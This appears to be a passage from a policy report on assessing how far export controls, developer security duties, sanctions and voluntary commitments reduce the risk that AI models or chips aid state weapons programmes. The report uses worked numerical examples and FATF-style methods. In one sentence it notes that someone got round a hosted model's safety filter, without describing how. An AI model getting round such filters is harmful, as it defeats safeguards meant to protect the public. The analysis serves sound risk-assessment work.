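Brockmann says export controls already cover AI transfers destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that the international standards for refusing them are clear. But the transfers are hard to detect. Files cross borders without going through customs, so authorities may need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. There are no equivalent standards for conventional arms, because governments have not agreed which military uses of AI deserve special restriction.

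He recommends that governments say which uses of AI should trigger controls, explain how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", and consider listing a few sensitive technologies. Governments could also widen controls on military end users in high-risk countries. These wider controls seem the most useful option against a state weapons programme, because they depend on who receives the model, not on what it was built to do. They would still apply only if the supplier knew, or ought to have known, who the recipient was.

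### Security duties on developers

A licence requirement does not stop a thief, so rules against the theft of model weights have to make developers protect them. Several recent laws do this to some extent.

| Measure | Theft of weights | Weapons misuse | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models | Developer must assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
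| California's frontier law | Developer must publish how it secures unreleased weights | Developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | State authorities | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | General internal controls | General internal controls | Outside auditor | None |

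The EU's law is the most demanding because it sets a standard of protection, though the standard, "adequate", is vague. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it must say which attackers they intend to stop, and the list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". A foreign intelligence service counts only if the developer expects to be targeted by one, although a leading developer would find it hard to argue that it doesn't.

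The code also requires signatories to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In principle, this covers helping a state weapons programme, but neither the code nor the Act treats state programmes as a separate category. The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not regulate weapons work by European governments.

California's law, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they prevent insiders or outsiders from taking unreleased weights. The law does not set a security level, so a developer could comply by promising and delivering protection against criminals while remaining exposed to theft by a capable state.

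A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Losing its best model may matter more to the company than either fine, but $600 million could pay for many security staff.

Regulators have had little time to build an enforcement record. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to comply with its main duties. Illinois has passed a law on audits of frontier developers. An audit would help against theft if the auditor could test the developer's defences directly, but it would help much less if the auditor only compared the developer's documents with its promises.

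The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. The Associated Press reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Press accounts mention no specific duty to prevent theft by states or to identify customers who work for weapons programmes. A company that broke its promise might get bad publicity or lose favour with the administration, but no regulator could fine it for the breach.

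Congress is considering the Frontier Act, a binding national standard introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November 2026. The Act would set minimum safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Until this or a similar law passes, a developer's duty to keep model weights from a foreign weapons programme will depend partly on where the developer does business, but mostly on which attackers it has decided to plan for.

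## How mitigations are counted in the remaining risk

After identifying which rules apply to a route, an assessor judges how much they reduce its inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. The risk that remains is the residual risk. FATF advises that a high residual risk may mean that the controls are inadequate and that the country or firm should address the risk.

Inherent risk is hard to estimate when controls already exist, because nobody can observe what would happen without them. A better baseline than the number of violations is what a weapons programme would gain if no controls existed, whether or not it broke a rule. For example, there was no public evidence of large-scale chip smuggling to China before the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. An assessor who counted smuggled chips might therefore conclude that the controls had created the risk, even though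 a weapons institute could simply have bought the chips if there were no controls.

### Four questions about a control

Four questions help to establish how much credit a control deserves:

1. Does a rule exist?
2. Does it cover the route?
3. Do firms follow it?
4. Does it change what the adversary obtains?

The answer can be yes to one question and no to the next. For example, the American rule on rented computing power exists, but it does not cover an institute that rents less than the limit. If the institute rents more, the data centre may not check who owns it. Even if the data centre checks and refuses, the institute may lose little if it can run the same model on domestic chips.

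A rule can cover a route without stopping it, as one North Korean case shows. American prosecutors allege that between 2009 and 2019 a group used front companies and false documents to buy leaf tobacco for North Korean companies. According to the U.S. Treasury, American financial institutions processed at least 310 of the payments, worth about $74 million, and the trade earned North Korean entities an estimated $700 million. The banks may well have checked the names on the paperwork, but those names belonged to front companies. If the charges are right, an assessor who counted the sanctions, or the banks' checks, as fully effective would have badly underestimated the remaining risk.

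### How FATF separates laws from results

FATF's evaluations address part of this problem by rating countries on both *technical compliance* and *effectiveness*. The first is whether a country has the laws and procedures FATF requires, and the second is whether they work in practice, judged against 11 "Immediate Outcomes".

For proliferation financing, the legal standard is Recommendation 7, which requires countries to freeze without delay the assets of people and organisations on the UN lists. According to the Isle of Man GSC, the island's gambling regulator, authorities and financial institutions achieve the matching outcome, number 11, by implementing the UN sanctions so that nobody can raise or move funds for these weapons programmes. A "high" rating means a country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements.

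FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) reports that, as of April 2025, 46% of the 194 jurisdictions assessed in the fourth round of evaluations complied with Recommendation 7 only partially or not at all. About 54% therefore complied at least largely, but only 16% had high or substantial effectiveness (FATF, 2025). This last share was 45% among FATF's 38 own members and 10% among the 156 members of its regional partner bodies.

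Even if every effective jurisdiction had laws that were at least largely compliant, about 70% of the jurisdictions with such laws would still have fallen short on effectiveness.

An earlier RUSI paper points out that FATF revises its technical ratings after the first evaluation but not its effectiveness ratings, so these figures may not reflect later improvements. FATF also rates each jurisdiction separately. A country could do well because a procurement network had moved to a neighbouring country, and the weapons programme might have lost very little. The ratings are therefore better evidence on the third question than on the fourth.

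The findings concern financial sanctions, so the share of AI controls that work may not be 16%. But they give an assessor good reason not to count an AI rule as reducing risk just because it exists.

National assessments often note that a rule exists without evaluating how well it works. Of the 23 assessments in RUSI's brief, 17 mention the country's legal framework, but only five evaluate how effectively it implements the sanctions. At least six of the 11 low or medium-low ratings therefore lacked such an evaluation. RUSI suggests that the ratings may reflect a common view that existing controls are sufficient.

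### Where assessments count mitigations

Published methods account for controls at different stages of an assessment. RUSI's 2019 guide for governments counts them as part of vulnerability. It treats "legal and institutional" factors as one of five kinds of structural vulnerability, all of which can lessen or worsen a threat. An assessor using this method therefore gives a country with strong laws a lower vulnerability rating and makes no separate deduction for those laws later.

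RUSI's guide for financial firms uses a *later deduction*. The firm rates its inherent risk, then the effectiveness of its controls, and uses both ratings to work out its residual risk. NBFIRA's *Conducting an Institutional Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment Guidance Note* (2025), issued by Botswana's regulator of non-bank financial firms, sets out the same steps in the same order.

The U.S. Treasury considers regulation, supervision and enforcement in its final judgment about risk. But its definition of vulnerability already includes weak laws and authorities' failure to investigate networks properly, so the same weakness in enforcement could be counted twice. Since the Treasury publishes no scores, outsiders can't tell whether this happened in 2026.

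FATF's 2021 guidance leaves even more room for double counting. It lists regulatory loopholes under inherent risk and weak laws under vulnerability. It also treats the strength of controls as a factor in likelihood, and then defines residual risk as what remains after mitigation. An assessor who completed each step separately could count a single screening law four times, although a careful assessor can apply the guidance consistently.

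National assessments treat "vulnerability" as an input to risk, but RUSI's guide for firms uses the word for the result, because a firm that knows its residual risk (the risk left after its controls) also knows how vulnerable it is. If a government collected these ratings from chip distributors and entered them in its national assessment as vulnerability, the figures would already reflect the distributors' controls, so deducting those controls again would understate the risk.

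### A control on route X

The invented route X has a 50% chance of an attempt, a 50% chance of success if tried, and a gain of three months, so the expected gain is 0.75 months. Suppose distributors start checking end users more carefully, which halves the chance of success:

0.5 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.375 months

The vulnerability estimate already includes the control, which lowered it from 50% to 25%. If another team then halves the result to allow for "control effectiveness", it counts the same control twice and reports an expected gain of 0.1875 months. The programme's true expected gain is double that.

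To avoid counting the control twice, the assessor can either lower the chance of success from 50% to 25% and deduct nothing later, or leave it at 50% and deduct the control's effect once at the end. Both methods give 0.375.

The figure of 0.1875 would be correct if two separate controls each stopped half the attempts that got past the other. But real controls often overlap. If a distributor and a chip designer both rely on the same end-user certificate, a forgery that deceives one will probably deceive the other. In the extreme case, the second control adds nothing and the figure stays at 0.375.

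Adding up the credits for two independent controls would also be wrong. With both in place, one attempt in eight would still succeed, compared with one in two before, and the expected gain would be 0.1875 months, a quarter of the original. Each control removes 0.375 months on its own, so adding the credits would suggest that the risk had fallen to zero.

### Attempts that move to another route

An institute blocked on one route may try another. The control cuts the chance that the institute tries route X and succeeds from 25% to 12.5%, so the probability of a newly blocked attempt is 0.125. If the institute always responds by switching to another route, with a 40% chance of success and a gain of two months, this adds 0.125 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.1 months to the remaining risk.

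| Case | Expected gain to the programme | Credit for the control |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.75 months | None |
| Blocked attempts end there | 0.375 months | 0.375 months |
| Blocked attempts move to the other route | 0.475 months | 0.275 months |

Attempts on route X that would have failed even without the control might also move. If they do, the expected gain is 0.95 months without the control and 0.675 months with it. The remaining risk is then higher than in the table, but the credit is still 0.275 months, because these attempts would have moved with or without the control.

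The credit depends on how good the substitute is:

credit = probability of newly blocked attempts × (gain on the old route − expected gain on the new one)

Here the credit is 0.125 × (3 − 0.8) = 0.275 months. If the substitute were an open-weight model that was certain to be available and saved 2.5 months, the credit would fall to about 0.06 months, even though the control would work just as well on its own route.

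An institute that learned about the control beforehand might never try route X. If it had time for only one attempt, it would now gain an average of 0.75 months on route X or 0.8 months on the other route. If it chose the other route, the remaining risk would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 months.

Displacement is a familiar problem in finance. FATF warns that customers whom banks turn away may go to unregulated providers, and that proliferators deliberately target jurisdictions that think they have little exposure. North Korea's bankers kept doing substantial business from China and Russia as other countries closed to them, so the number of closures does not measure how much harder their work became.

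Displacement between AI routes is harder to observe, because an institute that downloads a model after losing its chip supplier leaves little trace. An assessor can still identify the best remaining route and report the credit given to the mitigation with and without displacement.

### Evidence that should earn credit

Inspections are most informative when inspectors choose sites at random and arrive unannounced. Suppose they visit 60 randomly chosen data centres and find no diverted chips. If 5% of all sites had diverted chips, the chance of finding none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. This inference holds only if inspectors can recognise diversion. In the Super Micro-linked case, prosecutors allege that a compliance team counted more than 2,000 dummy servers as real ones.

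Outside testers can measure a control's *detection rate*, the share of attempts it catches. If testers placed 20 covert orders with chip sellers and the sellers refused 15, the measured rate would be 75%. With so few orders, the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 90%. A state would probably prepare a better cover story than the testers, so the rate against a weapons programme may be lower.

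Outside tests of AI developers should get more credit when the testers had more freedom. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, and want auditors to set their own criteria and disclose their financial ties to the developer.

Credit for a test also needs to expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. For a hosted model, credit for a filter would lapse if someone got round it, as happened with Claude Fable 5, and would return only after a new test.

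*Time to detection* matters differently on each route. Suppose a hosted account would save a programme four months, spread evenly over a year of work. If the provider closes the account after three months, the programme saves only about one month, unless it opens another account. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't reduce what the thief has by discovering the theft. Late discovery of chip smuggling falls between these cases, because sellers can refuse further orders but the chips already delivered keep working.

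### Why a rise in seizures is ambiguous

The number of goods that officials seize depends on how much smugglers send and what share of it officials catch. These invented figures compare one year with three possible versions of the next.

| Year | Chips sent | Share seized | Chips seized | Chips that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Next year, better enforcement | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
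| Next year, more smuggling | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 1,800 |
| Next year, better enforcement that deters smugglers | 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |

Seizures double if enforcement catches twice the share of smuggled chips, but they also double if smuggling doubles, in which case twice as many chips get through. In the best case for the government, seizures stay the same, because stricter enforcement catches twice the share but has also discouraged half the trade.

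To tell these cases apart, an assessor needs an independent estimate of the total sent or of the detection rate. Epoch AI estimates that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of the computing power in diverted AI chips, a range far too wide to tell them apart. A rise in the price of smuggled chips relative to legal ones would be weak evidence that controls had made the chips scarcer, although higher demand could have the same effect.

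How much credit a seizure deserves also depends on its timing. American customs officers detained the 200 military radios before they could reach Russia, so that seizure clearly deserves credit. In the alleged Swiss front-company scheme, the US government seized digital assets and later sued to keep about $585,000 that it links to the Iranian defendant or his company. Losing the money may make future purchases harder, but the components had already gone to Iran.

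### Promises and controls that can end

A voluntary commitment should count as reducing the remaining risk if the company keeps it and someone outside the company can confirm this. Nvidia's promise to make some foreign cloud customers install location software should therefore count for little until the customers have installed it and auditors can check the reports. The White House accord has no legal penalty, so its value depends on what the companies and their auditors do.

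The assessor also has to consider whether the commitment will last. If the control on route X is voluntary and has a 60% chance of still being in force when the institute makes its attempt, the credit falls from 0.275 months to 0.6 × 0.275 = 0.165 months, and the remaining risk rises to 0.585 months. Even this may be too much credit, since the institute could wait for the company to drop the control. The credit would then be limited to the length of the delay.

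Companies may be most tempted to drop a commitment when competitors catch up or they start losing customers because of a control. They can also keep a commitment but redefine it, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it revised the wording of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Assessors should record the exact wording of each commitment they credit and reassess the credit whenever that wording changes.

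Legal controls can also end. A UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea from 2009 but disbanded after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. The United States and its partners have since set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The sanctions remain in force, so an assessor who looked only at the rules would miss the loss of the panel's monitoring.

Controls can also return, as when UN sanctions on Iran that had ended under the 2015 nuclear agreement came back into force in September 2025. Assessors should credit them again from that date, but reimposing sanctions does not remove anything Iran acquired in the meantime.

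A binding rule therefore does not automatically deserve more credit than a promise. If a developer voluntarily lets outsiders test its security and they repeatedly fail to steal the weights, their failure is better evidence of lower risk than an unenforced law. The law has the advantage that the developer can't cancel it alone.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has released a model's weights, the assessment no longer counts the developer's account checks, refusals and monitoring as reducing the risk from that model. A later ban can still reduce the risk from the developer's next model. Removing the files from download sites might stop a newcomer, but a weapons institute that wanted the model would probably have already saved a copy.

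Releases by other developers also limit the credit for controls on a hosted model. Suppose access to a closed model would save a programme four months, spread evenly over a two-year project, and the provider keeps the programme out. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the programme can use it for the remaining 18 months and still save three months, so the provider's controls have denied it only one month of savings.

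Some other controls still count after a release. The institute needs hardware, and the largest open models need dozens of advanced chips, so chip controls can count as a mitigation if the institute has no other source of computing power. Likewise, once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer's security no longer counts for that model, but chip controls may still slow the thief down.

Before a model's weights are released, an assessor should estimate the residual risk twice, once with the model still hosted and once with the weights public. The second estimate should leave out every control that depends on the developer being able to see users, refuse them or close their accounts.
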